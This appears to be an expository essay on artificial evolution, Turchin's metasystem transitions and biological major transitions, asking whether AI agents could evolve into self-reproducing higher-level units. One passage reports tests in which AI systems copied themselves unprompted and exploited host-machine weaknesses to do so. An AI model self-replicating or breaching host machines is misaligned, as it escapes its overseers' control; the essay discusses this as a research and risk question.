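# Open-ended artificial evolution and the emergence of higher-level control and coordination in AI systems

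## What it means for a new level of control to evolve

In artificial evolution, computer programs evolve by the process Darwin described in living things. Programs in a population make slightly altered copies of themselves, and some versions leave more copies than others. Researchers have run such populations for more than thirty years, at first mainly to study evolution itself. AI developers now use related methods to improve programs and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, often over many steps). An old question is whether such a population, left to evolve or train, could organise itself into a larger unit that directs its own parts.

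New levels of control have evolved several times in living things. The ancestors of every animal were single cells that each fed, moved and divided independently. In an animal's body, most cells divide only when signals from their surroundings allow it, and almost none except eggs and sperm leave descendants that outlive the body. During this transition, the cells began to act together, something began to regulate them, and the body began to reproduce as a whole. These changes are easy to confuse, and a claim that AI systems are forming "a new level of organisation" means little unless it is clear which change is meant.

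### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three requirements: individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they reproduce (heredity). As long as all three hold, the population changes. The resemblance between parent and offspring doesn't have to be genetic, and Lewontin pointed out that it could just as well come from culture. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, that strain makes up a growing share of the population.

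Something can meet the requirements without being alive. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put a molecule of RNA into a tube with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying mistakes produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over. One variant resisted a chemical that slowed copying. With the chemical present, this variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the variant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

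Programs can meet the requirements in the same way. Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves inside a simulated world, and Tierra and Avida are two well-known platforms for evolving them. Copying errors supply the variation, copying itself supplies the heredity, and some programs copy themselves faster than others. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains that many experimenters build genome copying, or the making of offspring, into the simulation as a fixed rule, and that only some studies let copying itself evolve.

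Copying alone is not enough for evolution, because selection has nothing to work on in a population of perfect copies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in host machines to do so. They grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release about their earlier paper, they think AI agents may soon lead to systems that meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution. Their critic Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how near it is.

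Software already evolves under tests that people control. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), agents rewrite their own code, test each altered version, and build the next generation on the changes that worked. Motivated by such systems, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare three kinds of evolution in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed for life and only selection changes the population. Lamarckian evolution adds learning, and offspring inherit the results. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, keep the best, and decide how many to try. Lo and Zhao prove that, when learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted individuals are rare at the start. So software can satisfy Lewontin's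 requirements and still evolve at a pace that biology gives us little help in predicting.

Their model also helps with the idea of a lineage, which is an ancestor together with its line of descendants. Every individual inherits a probability *f* of taking action *a*, and otherwise takes action *b*. In each generation the environment, which is the same for everyone, decides which action works: *a* with probability *p*, *b* with probability 1 − *p*. Individuals that took the working action have *m* offspring and the others have none. On a logarithmic scale, the lineage's expected growth per generation is

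log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is largest when *f* = *p*. Suppose that *a* works 70% of the time and that successful individuals have two offspring. Any one individual has the best odds if it always takes *a*, but a lineage with that habit dies out the first time *b* is the action that works. A lineage whose members split 70 to 30 grows by about 9% a generation in the long run. One that splits evenly stays the same size, and one that splits 90 to 10 shrinks by about 7%. The behaviour that spreads is the one that serves the line of descent, which need not be the one that serves a member on the day.

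Lewontin's requirements also don't specify what the "individuals" are. He observed that the three statements still describe evolution if "population" replaces "individual". They also apply to molecules and whole ecological communities. Anything that meets the requirements is a unit of selection. One unit can exist inside another, and selection on the two can act in opposite directions. In the mould *Aspergillus*, for instance, a mutant hereditary particle multiplies at the expense of the normal kind when both share a cell, but cells left with only the mutant die.

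Cancer is the same conflict inside an animal, where cells that divide without restraint crowd out the rest. These cells usually die with the animal, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that pass from one animal to the next and have become evolving lineages of their own. An animal therefore has to maintain the union of its cells, and parts can leave that union. Lewontin cautioned in 1970 that biologists had plenty of theory about selection above and below the level of the organism but almost no direct evidence for it. That caution still applies to discussions of evolving AI collectives.

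*Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how philosophers of biology divide the notion of a unit further. A replicator makes copies of itself, as a gene does. An interactor, such as a body, meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success or failure determines which replicators multiply. The distinction is useful for AI because developers copy files of code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they test running agents or teams of agents. A team that succeeds or fails as a whole is already an interactor, even if developers still copy its members one at a time.

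### Control

The word "control" in this subject comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems use information to steer towards goals. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, define it as maintaining a goal by actively compensating for disturbances. For example, human body temperature has to stay between roughly 35 and 40 degrees Celsius, and a person sweats or shivers when the weather pushes it away from the middle of that range.

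Valentin Turchin, the founder of one of the two theories treated below, and three co-authors describe how control works in *Control*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetic philosophy. A controller acts on a controlled system and perceives the effect, mixed with any outside disturbances. It compares this perception with its goal and acts again to reduce the difference. The controller may change the controlled system in any way, and may even destroy it, but the controlled system affects the controller only by changing what it perceives. When two systems control each other, Turchin and his co-authors count two such relations.

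The definition of control is deliberately wide. The goal may be built into the controller with no separate part to represent it, and in limiting cases other elements of the loop may be missing too. In *The Metasystem Transition*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn even count the mere holding together of cells in the first multicellular organisms as a rudimentary control mechanism. Holding cells together involves no perception or compensation, so it would be hard to call it control on Heylighen and Joslyn's definition. The tests below use this stricter sense because almost any set of connected parts would satisfy the wide one.

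### Coordination, regulation and individuality

A flock of starlings turns together though no bird leads it. Each bird adjusts its position and heading to those of its neighbours, much as Romeo controls his distance from Juliet in an example from Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*. Each bird controls its own movement, but nothing controls the flock as a whole. The flock is coordinated, meaning that what one part does depends on what the others do, and a joint pattern results. Showing coordination requires ruling out a common cause, since birds that all flee the same hawk will also move alike. One test is to startle a single bird and see whether the others adjust. Another is to stop the parts from perceiving one another and see whether the pattern disappears. The equivalent test for a group of AI agents is to cut the messages between them and check whether they do any worse than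 the same agents working separately.

Turchin and Joslyn give the formation of an army from conscripts as a typical case of a new hierarchy of control. Unlike a flock, an army has a headquarters that receives reports, compares them with a plan and sends orders. It can do this even when the parts do not coordinate with one another, as with sentries at distant posts who answer only to their commander. Marken describes a controlled variable as one that a system keeps at a reference state despite disturbances, which suggests a two-step test for this kind of regulation. The first step is to disturb some property of the whole, for example by pulling a company out of the line, and see whether anything restores it. Recovery alone does not show that headquarters is responsible, because a flock also closes up after a hawk flies through it. The second step is to disable the supposed regulator while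 leaving the parts in working order. If gaps in the line now stay open, headquarters was doing the regulating. This step is harder when regulation is spread over all the parts, because there is no single thing to switch off.

Armies do not produce offspring that inherit their habits. States raise new armies, and soldiers have their children outside the army. A regiment may last for centuries while every member is replaced. Rainey uses the phrase "persistence without descent" for AI systems that developers keep retraining and updating, and the phrase also describes such a regiment.

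An animal reproduces as a whole. Its offspring starts as a single cell and grows to resemble the parent in features that no cell has, such as leg length. Lewontin's requirements then apply to the body, and biologists speak of a new individual. An individual in this sense doesn't need a central controller. A sponge, for example, reproduces without a nervous system. Establishing individuality requires following wholes over generations to see whether they vary, whether some leave more offspring than others, and whether offspring resemble their parents. The standard measure of this resemblance is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. *Trait heritability in major transitions* uses models to show that a trait's heritability can be higher for groups of cells than for the cells themselves. The models assume that the cells in a group are genetically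 identical and reproduce asexually, so the result does not carry over to groups of unrelated members.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) require that the parts of a new whole can no longer reproduce on their own and that little conflict remains among them. The cellular slime mould *Dictyostelium* meets neither condition. Its cells can live singly for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only when conditions turn harsh, and cheats can then exploit the others. A team of AI agents could end up in a similar in-between position. Suppose that developers copy the whole team, including its instructions and division of tasks, vary it a little, and keep the versions that score best. There is then variation, heredity and unequal reproduction at the level of the team. But anyone can still copy one of its models separately, so the parts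 have not lost the ability to reproduce on their own.

People confuse the three outcomes partly because biologists define the last, a new individual, in terms of the first, coordination. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* adopts a definition in which an individual consists of interdependent parts that act in a coordinated manner towards common reproductive goals. Every individual in that sense is coordinated, but a well-coordinated group is not necessarily a new individual, as the flock shows.

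New individuals have formed through two kinds of transition, which the biologist David Queller named fraternal and egalitarian. In a fraternal transition, relatives unite, as when the daughters of one cell stay together and become a body. In an egalitarian transition, the partners are unrelated, as when one microbe came to live inside another and their descendants became the complex cell of animals and plants. Rainey notes that relatives already share most of their heredity but need a way for the group to reproduce, with a regulated life cycle, whereas unrelated partners need to align their reproductive interests and have some way of being inherited together. In software, a team made of copies of one model resembles the fraternal case and a team of models from rival developers resembles the egalitarian one, but the resemblance matters for evolution only if success at being copied is at stake.

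Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing novelty instead of settling into a fixed state or repeating itself. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes a disagreement about whether such a system will eventually produce new levels too. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the idea of major transitions, held that the ones in life's history could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. Another view is that any particular transition is an accident, but open-ended evolution is bound to produce some. If the first view is right, running an artificial world for longer does not guarantee that a new level will evolve.

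### Where the two theories came from

Cybernetics grew out of Norbert Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* and the Macy Conferences, held between 1944 and 1953. Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, extended it to the whole history of life and culture in *The Phenomenon of Science*, which appeared in English in 1977. His theory holds that the major steps of evolution are metasystem transitions, in which a new mechanism begins to control systems that previously had no such control above them. The biological theory started from reproduction. Leo Buss argued in 1987 that evolution assembled individuals such as animals from entities that once reproduced independently. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry generalised the idea in a 1995 book and paper, listing eight major evolutionary transitions. After most of these, units that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger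 unit. Critics objected that the list lacked theoretical unity because it also included changes in how information passes between generations, such as the origin of language. Biologists have since narrowed the idea to the appearance of a new population of evolutionary individuals, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) recounts.

The origin of animals counts as a transition under both theories, but the formation of an army counts only under Turchin's. If a coordinating program came to direct a group of AI agents, that would also count only under Turchin's theory until the group began to reproduce as a unit.

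## Turchin's theory of metasystem transitions

Turchin (1977) recalls in *The Phenomenon of Science* that he first used the idea of a metasystem transition to analyse the notations of science, and later found that it could also describe the history of life. In arithmetic, for example, a formula directs someone's calculations, whereas in algebra people follow rules to rearrange the formulas themselves, so a higher level now controls the formula. Turchin saw the same pattern in animals, where a new part of the nervous system comes to control what used to be the highest part. The historian Loren Graham warned in the foreword that critics would ask whether the book made the term "metasystem transition" clear enough.

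### The definition

Turchin and Joslyn later gave a stepwise definition on Principia Cybernetica Web. It begins with any system S and some number of copies of it, which may vary. A larger system S′ unites these copies and has an additional mechanism that controls how they behave and how new ones are produced. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and its creation is a metasystem transition. When animals evolved, for example, S was a free-living cell and S′ was the body.

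The mechanism has to control both the production and the behaviour of the copies. An animal's body does both, since it regulates when its cells divide. An army directs its soldiers but produces them only if recruitment counts as production. If an army qualifies even without producing its soldiers, as Turchin and Joslyn hold, the definition loses its only link to reproduction.

The scope of a transition is the system S it starts from, and the scale is the number of copies it unites. For the army, the scope is the individual conscript, because a transition can occur within part of a larger system without changing the rest of society. The smallest possible scale is one, in which case a controller appears above a single system that has not multiplied.

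Turchin and Joslyn also describe transitions by what a system does. If A is the activity at the top level of control, a transition produces a new top activity A′, and

control of A = A′.

The formula lets an observer identify a transition without knowing how the system works inside, but it doesn't always agree with the stepwise definition. In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, a chapter of the 1977 book, Turchin says that the joining of cells into multicellular organisms is purely structural and "not describable in functional terms", because single cells could already respond to their surroundings. This step has no line of its own in the formula's account of evolution, even though it fits the stepwise definition and is the classic example of a metasystem transition on Principia Cybernetica Web.

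### From movement to culture

Turchin traces metasystem transitions from the first organs of movement to human society. In each transition, the system gains the ability to adjust an activity that had been fixed or left to chance.

| Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| control of position = movement | Parts of a cell lie wherever chance puts them | Membranes, cilia and flagella move them |
| control of movement = irritability (simple reflex) | The cell moves regardless of its surroundings | A stimulus at one point sets off movement |
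| control of irritability = complex reflex | Stimuli act directly on the organs of movement | A nerve net comes between them, and the response also depends on a goal |
| control of reflexes = associating | The animal inherits all its responses | It forms new connections from experience |
| control of associating = thinking | Experience decides which connections form | A person combines them freely in imagination |
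| control of thinking = culture | Each person thinks alone | Society passes on language and ways of thinking |

Turchin explains the early steps by ordinary natural selection. He points out in *The Initial Stages of Evolution* that a plant's intake of light depends on its leaf area, so it gains little by moving about. An amoeba takes in food from the water around it and gets more when fresh water flows past, so even aimless movement helps. Moving towards food is better still, but it requires sensors and a channel from them to the organs of movement.

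Principia Cybernetica's *Epistemology*, a dialogue Turchin wrote in 1995 between himself and an imaginary sceptic, names the later stages after animals. A hydra pricked with a needle squeezes itself into a ball. An ant has elaborate programmes of behaviour but cannot revise them, whereas a dog learns. If a dog knows how to drag a bench and how to jump from one, and there is food behind a fence, Turchin says it will not think of dragging the bench to the fence, because dragging brings no reward by itself and the jump isn't possible yet. A person joins the two steps in imagination, and can also discard a dangerous plan without trying it. Turchin admits that his dog is schematic, and in *The Phenomenon of Science* he presents the whole account of thinking as a hypothesis.

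The last step divided the theory's supporters. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels who worked with Turchin, objected that society only restricts how people exchange thoughts and does not create new systems of thinking. Turchin replied in the dialogue that society does create them, by turning the thoughts of individuals into systems of thought and implanting these in the next generation. He added that no isolated person could produce a culture, even in a million years.

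### Why the parts multiply

The sceptic in the dialogue complains that there is "something mystical" about how a new controller appears, and Turchin concedes that there is no general mechanism. A controller can emerge when a slightly stronger social animal gets more food and so becomes stronger still, or when the first person in a group to own a gun stops the others from getting one. Control can also be exercised by a distinct manager, as in a later theory by John Stewart, or through norms that all members share, as in work by Heylighen and Donald Campbell.

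Turchin's law of branching growth of the penultimate level holds that once a controller exists, the systems directly beneath it multiply. His argument starts from the limits of trial and error. Five units can be arranged in a row in 5! = 120 orders, and evolution can try them all. For a hundred units, the number of orders has 158 digits, and no process could search more than a tiny fraction of them in the age of the universe. A workable arrangement therefore has to be found while the units are still few. That arrangement can then serve as a single building block in something larger, and the search begins again with a small number of units.

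Growth then becomes an advantage. Turchin reasons that the energy holding a structure together increases with its volume, while disturbances from outside increase with its surface. Doubling the width of a cube multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. Control also makes extra parts useful. A hundred light receptors are no more use to an animal than one unless something combines their signals. Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* describes a positive feedback in which more varied parts make a better controller worthwhile, and that controller can then handle still more variety. Change speeds up, then slows again near a new equilibrium.

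Turchin's first example is the genetic code. DNA and RNA are chains of four kinds of nucleotide, and the order of the nucleotides specifies which proteins a cell makes. A longer chain is of little use until something can read it. Once the code existed, an added stretch could specify another protein, and chains grew to many thousands of nucleotides. Multicellular bodies began as small clusters of cooperating cells. A cell that joins an unregulated cluster is mostly one more competitor for food, but in a body that directs its cells, a new cell can specialise as muscle or nerve and leave other functions to other cells. Bodies could then grow from a few cells to the size of present-day animals.

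Turchin says explicitly that under this law the controller comes first and the parts multiply afterwards. The law is testable only if "control" has its stricter sense. A case in which large numbers of parts lived together for a long time before anything controlled them would then count against it. In Turchin and Joslyn's wide sense, which covers cells that merely hold together, every cluster has a controller from the moment it forms, so no fossil or experiment could show the opposite order.

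### Transitions in computing

Engineers have built several of Turchin and Joslyn's examples. The highest level in a mechanical calculator is the execution of the four operations of arithmetic. John von Neumann's idea of storing programs as data added a level, because a program now decided which operations the hardware performed. Fortran, an early programming language that did not depend on one make of machine, added another. A translator reads what the programmer has written and produces the program that the machine will run. (The human user is always above all of these, so Turchin and Joslyn leave the user out.)

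The branching law fits the Fortran case quite well. Writing machine instructions by hand took a great deal of labour, and each program ran on only one type of computer. A translator turns a short text into a long machine program, and the same text can be translated into different programs for different computers. Machine programs multiplied, which made better translators worth building. But computers were also becoming cheaper, so the growth alone doesn't show that the translator caused it. The translator is also a doubtful controller in the strict sense, because it writes the machine program but receives no information back when the program runs.

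Supercompilation is a closer match. organism.earth's *Valentin Turchin* credits Turchin with inventing both the technique and the programming language Refal. A supercompiler is a program that takes another program and some of its inputs, leaves the other inputs unspecified, and follows the computation along every path that is still possible. It then writes a new program that contains only what those paths need. For example, if the original program raises *x* to the power *n* by repeating a loop *n* times, and the supercompiler knows that *n* is 3, it can replace the loop and its counter with *x* × *x* × *x*.

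The technique becomes more powerful when the program being followed is itself an interpreter, which carries out programs that it receives as text. If code(F) is the text of a program F, an interpreter Int satisfies

Int(code(F), *x*) = F(*x*).

A supercompiler that receives the interpreter Int and code(F), with *x* left unspecified, can produce a program that computes F(*x*) directly. This in effect translates F, though nobody wrote a translator. A supercompiler is itself a program, so another copy can take it as input, which adds a further level by the same method. Principia Cybernetica's *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"*, a 1995 collection of papers on the theory, uses "metacomputation" as the general name for programs manipulating other programs or themselves. Here a metasystem transition is a design method. Unlike in the origin of animals, a builder chooses in advance what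 the new level will control and can check whether the new program gives the same answers as the old one and runs faster.

### Heylighen's constraints on variety

Heylighen rebuilt the theory in a 1995 paper, *(Meta)systems as Constraints on Variation*. He uses "variety" to mean the range of states something can be in, and "constraint" to mean whatever keeps some of those states from occurring. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) illustrate constraint with berries. If berries can be small or large and green or red, there are four combinations. If every small berry is green and every large one red, only two combinations occur, and a berry's colour can be predicted from its size. For Heylighen, a system is a constraint of this kind, and its parts belong together to the extent that they don't vary independently.

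Heylighen's abstract in *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen* defines metasystems as "constrained variations of constrained variety". A liver cell, for instance, is a constrained variety because it does only some of the things a cell's chemistry allows. The body is a metasystem because it restricts how the cell's activity changes over time. Heylighen distinguishes metasystems from supersystems. A crystal seems to be a supersystem, because its atoms hold one another in place but nothing governs how their arrangement changes. Turchin, however, had counted crystallisation as a metasystem transition. Heylighen also treats control as one special kind of constraint, exerted by a separate system, so his definition allows a new level with no separate controller.

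In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which he wrote with Joslyn, Turchin called the metasystem transition "the quantum of evolution", and the editors of the 1995 collection spoke of a discrete jump. Heylighen instead sees phases of faster change within a continuous movement towards greater variety, driven by the feedback behind the branching law. If he is right, a transition may have no exact moment, and an observer would have to look for acceleration. He also adds events that Turchin's sequence leaves out, such as the origin of sexual reproduction. *Principia Cybernetica* identifies the metasystem in that case as the species, because offspring always differ genetically from their parents and only the shared pool of genes persists. Heylighen's definition therefore excludes some of Turchin's cases but admits others that are at least as strange, since it is hard to say what in a species controls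 its members.

### Prediction

The editors of the 1995 collection claimed that the theory could predict the next level of organisation. In the dialogue, Turchin forecast that human nervous systems will one day exchange information directly, and that some higher system of control over the joined network must accompany their integration. He gave no date and named no observation that would prove him wrong. The same dialogue contains a more modest position, that the law of evolution "only sets the boundary between the possible and the impossible" and that further progress may never come. Heylighen (1996), in *The Growth of Structural and Functional Complexity during Evolution*, likewise argues that evolution has a preferred direction but a wholly unpredictable course.

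This is a reasonable defence, since the laws of thermodynamics also rule things out without forecasting history. But a theory that sets limits has to let us tell which side of the limit a case falls on, and ant colonies show that Turchin's does not. He grants that an anthill "may be justifiably called a single organism", with specialised members that cannot live outside it. But he denies that it is a new stage of evolution, because ants do not create new models of the world, and he calls the anthill a blind alley. He made that judgement knowing how ants had turned out, and nothing in the definition would have let an observer of the first colonies reach it.

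The argument from combinations is easier to test. It implies that evolution should assemble large, organised systems in stages from smaller ones that already work, and that a search that has to find the whole arrangement at once should fail. Researchers can test these predictions on a computer, but the argument does not predict which small systems will unite, or when.

### Width

Because the minimum scale is one subsystem, fitting a thermostat to a heater is a metasystem transition, and so is adding a program that checks the output of one other program. The theory's defenders accept this but grade the transitions. In *Differentiation*, Joslyn, Heylighen and Turchin (1992) call transitions "richest" only when they are flexible and unite many subsystems, as in multicellular organisms and societies. This is a fair answer as far as scale goes, because a thermostat does control the heater, and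 counting it as a transition doesn't make it as important as the origin of animals.

The word "control" is a bigger problem. In the dialogue, Turchin counts the joining of two hydrogen atoms into a molecule as a metasystem transition, with the shared electrons regulating the distance *x* between the nuclei. If *x*₀ is the resting distance, *p* the momentum, *m* the mass, *F* the force and *k* the stiffness of the bond, his equations are

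d*x*/d*t* = *p*/*m*,  *F* = −*k*(*x* − *x*₀),  d*p*/d*t* = *F*.

Turchin and Heylighen (1996) list the harmonic oscillator, a weight on a frictionless spring, as an example of control. But after a push, the weight oscillates forever without settling at its rest position *x*₀, whereas a person who shivers in the cold does get warmer. Turchin acknowledges the oscillation and says that the molecule keeps its identity, but a kicked stone also keeps its identity, so this does not distinguish control. He also allows a special case in which the controller perceives nothing, and gives the example of cosmic rays that cause mutations in genes.

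Turchin, Heylighen and colleagues (1996) call theirs "a very broad view of control". Turchin's reply to worries about this breadth is that controllers differ in strength, and that one with almost no binding energy practically doesn't exist. But the theory needs the stricter sense of control to distinguish a bond from a regulator, because differences in strength only separate strong bonds from weak ones. Many of the theory's examples, including reflexes, learning and perhaps armies, still count as control in the stricter sense, but molecules and crystals do not.

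### Progress

Turchin and Joslyn claim that metasystem transitions provide "a kind of objective quantitative measure of evolution" that can distinguish progress from regress. The natural measure is the number of levels, but writers count them differently. Turchin's sequence has five steps from the simple reflex to human society. Heylighen's has six over the same range, because he puts what he calls metarationality between thinking and society. Turchin also says that nerve nets probably developed through a series of transitions, which he combines into one for convenience. His sequence begins with organs of movement, so it excludes organisms such as oaks, which are large, long-lived and made of many specialised cells.

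Responding to the general form of this objection in 1996, Heylighen agreed that complexity depends partly on which distinctions an observer makes, but argued that some choices are better than others. A description of a building can omit the molecules in its bricks, because clay and concrete bricks do the same job, but a description of a living cell has to include its molecules, because the cell's working depends on which ones it contains. This difference lies in the objects, and it limits how freely an observer can add or remove levels. Heylighen's argument therefore gives the claim to objectivity some support. It supports comparing two systems on the same set of distinctions, such as one program before and after it acquires a supervisor, but does not provide a single scale for ranking a hydra, an oak and a Fortran translator.

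## When groups of organisms become one organism

Turchin treated the history of life as a series of steps upwards, but Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they do. Some lineages nevertheless became more complex, and they suggested that a small number of transitions were responsible. In most of these, units that had reproduced separately stopped doing so. This is puzzling because natural selection ought to favour any part that goes on reproducing at the expense of the others.

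### The list and its revision

*Early evolution without a tree of life* gives the original list of transitions. In the first two, replicating molecules became enclosed in compartments and genes joined into chromosomes. Then DNA and proteins took over work that RNA had done alone. The remaining transitions produced the complex cell, sexual reproduction, multicellular organisms, colonies such as those of ants, and human societies.

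Okasha (2022) points out in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry described a transition in two ways, as a change in how organisms store and transmit information and as a loss of independent reproduction. The origin of multicellular bodies fits both descriptions, but the origin of language fits only the first, because people who learned to speak continued to reproduce independently.

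Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, kept both descriptions and called the dual approach "a feature rather than a bug". As Okasha reads him, the two kinds of change tend to occur together. For example, a dividing liver cell has to produce more liver cells, even though skin cells carry the same genes, so a body with several cell types needs a way to pass on cell type as well as genes.

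Szathmáry's revised list has seven transitions. He made the origin of chromosomes part of the origin of cells, and the origin of sex part of the origin of the complex cell. One reason for demoting sex was that mating pairs do not have mating pairs as offspring. He added the origin of plastids, the compartments in which plant cells carry out photosynthesis. Plastids descend from bacteria that other cells engulfed. Following the biologist Andrew Bourke, he also divided each transition into the formation, maintenance and transformation of the larger unit. In multicellular organisms, for example, cells first gained from being part of a larger group, then evolved programmed limits on cell division, and later set aside a separate line of cells for reproduction. Some transitions have the usual features but have not given rise to a great variety of descendants. Szathmáry calls these limited transitions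 and compares them to buds, because some may still diversify.

### Two steps and two tests

West and colleagues count only the formation of new individuals as major evolutionary transitions, leaving out the genetic code, sex and language. In their account, a cooperative group forms first, then becomes an individual once its members depend on one another and negligible conflict remains among them. Two members are in conflict when the outcome that would best spread one's genes differs from the outcome that would best spread the other's, even if they never fight. A group can be free of conflict in one respect and not in another. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, a colony forages as if it had a single purpose, but the queen and the workers are in conflict over the sex ratio of the offspring.

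Members of one species normally specialise only after they have formed a group, so the benefits of having both muscle and nerve cells cannot explain why cells first stuck together. Partners from different species, however, may already have different abilities when they meet.

### Why helping can spread

Helping uses up resources, so a member that accepts help and gives none should leave more offspring than the members it exploits. Biologists call such a member a cheat. According to West and colleagues, cooperation can evolve despite cheats if it brings an advantage and enough of that advantage returns to the helpers or their relatives. The advantage might be that cells in a clump escape predators that would eat them singly.

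William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when help to relatives will spread. Suppose that helping costs the helper *C* offspring and gives the beneficiary *B* extra offspring. Let *r* be their relatedness, which is roughly how much likelier the beneficiary is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's version of a gene. Helping spreads when

*rB* > *C*.

Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more. Then *C* = 1, *B* = 3 and *r* = 0.5, so *rB* is 1.5, which is greater than *C*, and helping spreads. If the beneficiary is a half-sibling, *r* = 0.25 and *rB* is 0.75, so helping does not spread. For genetically identical cells *r* = 1, so helping spreads whenever *B* is greater than *C*.

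Partners from different species need another way to benefit from helping each other. One way is for their reproduction to be linked. *Buchnera* bacteria live inside aphids and pass from mother to offspring, so a strain that keeps its aphid healthy has more young aphids to live in. Relatedness still matters among the bacteria, because if one host contains several strains, a strain that contributes nothing benefits from the work of the rest.

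Hosts can also enforce cooperation through sanctions, which can work even when the bacteria in a host are unrelated. Legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in their roots and give more resources to the more cooperative ones. A squid that uses glowing bacteria as camouflage eliminates those that do not glow.

### Specialisation and signals

Suppose two cells share the output of two tasks. Each cell has one unit of effort to spend, and a task yields the square of the effort each cell puts into it, added together. If both cells divide their effort equally, each task yields 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If each cell does only one task, each task yields 1, which is twice as much. Returns accelerate in this case, because the second half-unit of effort adds more than the first. If a task instead yields the square root of each cell's effort, two generalists get about 1.41 from each task and two specialists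 still get 1, so specialising makes them worse off.

Returns may accelerate because practice or equipment makes a task more efficient, or because two tasks interfere with each other. Some cyanobacteria, for example, both photosynthesise and turn nitrogen gas into ammonia. The enzyme that makes the ammonia breaks down quickly in oxygen, which photosynthesis releases, so separate cells do the two jobs. Researchers have seldom measured such trade-offs in particular species, as West and colleagues acknowledge, so in most cases nobody has shown that accelerating returns explain the division of labour.

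Specialists have to coordinate, and the signals they use give cheats another way to exploit the group. A cell might ignore a signal to contribute, or send a false one that makes others contribute more. Signals stay reliable if they are impossible to fake, if faking them does the sender more harm than good, or if sender and receiver benefit from the same outcome. The last condition matters most for a new individual, because whatever removes conflict among its parts also removes their reason to deceive. In experiments on bacteria that use small molecules to coordinate the release of shared substances, selection favoured signalling when relatedness was high and acted against it when relatedness was low.

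### Getting rid of conflict

A group can satisfy Hamilton's rule and still be full of conflict. Consider a young female insect that can either help her mother raise *B* more young or raise *C* of her own. If she is related to the mother's young by *r*ₕ and to her own by *r*ₒ, helping spreads when

*r*ₕ*B* > *r*ₒ*C*.

If her mother has mated with several males, the extra young may be half-siblings, so *r*ₕ = 0.25 while *r*ₒ = 0.5. With *B* = 3 and *C* = 1, she does better by helping (0.75 against 0.5). But her own young are still twice as closely related to her as half-siblings are, so selection favours replacing one of her mother's eggs with her own if she gets the chance. A larger benefit from cooperation does not change this, and West and colleagues conclude that it cannot make up for low relatedness in a major transition.

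If the mother keeps a single mate for life, her young are full siblings of the helper and both values are 0.5. One sibling is then worth one offspring, and selection favors whichever helper behavior produces more young in total. In a clone, both values are 1.

Groups can also suppress competition directly. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers destroy them so reliably that a worker gains almost nothing by laying. Biologists call this policing. Times Higher Education's *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes*, a review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 book, lists "central control" of uncooperative parts among the processes that maintain a transition. Here the biological theory comes closest to Turchin's. West and colleagues, however, think policing played only a limited part when relatives united, because clones and monogamous families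 have little competition to suppress and the gains from extra policing tend to level off before suppression is complete. They make an exception for some bees, ants and wasps, in which the sexes inherit differently and workers are more closely related to their own sons than to their brothers.

Biologists still disagree about how much conflict was present at the start. Jacobus Boomsma has argued that it played almost no role in the origin of bodies or insect colonies, since *r*ₕ = *r*ₒ in both. Bourke replies in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that this is right for bodies but doubtful for colonies. A worker in a monogamous family is as closely related to her siblings as to her offspring, so she loses no relatedness by mating and replacing the queen. Her sisters would then be raising nieces and nephews, who are less closely related to them than siblings are, so they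 have reason to resist. In a clonal body, no cell is worse off whichever cell reproduces.

Boomsma answers that colonies evolved only from families that were already closed to outside mates, which would rule out such replacements. Bourke considers this unproven, because females of many solitary bees and wasps mate with outsiders while still attached to a nest. He also notes that the first bodies could be free of conflict only because earlier transitions had brought selfish genes and the once-separate partners in the complex cell under control.

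### How members lose their independence

Mutual dependence usually seems to follow from extreme specialisation. In higher termites, for example, queens can no longer feed their young and workers can no longer reproduce. West and colleagues found almost no research on why such abilities disappear. Losing an unused ability may make a specialist more efficient, or the loss may happen by chance. When bacteria live inside a host in small populations without sex, harmful mutations can accumulate and disable useful genes. The host may then evolve to supply what the bacteria have lost. Hosts lose abilities too, and some corals now depend on their partners for an amino acid that the corals could once make.

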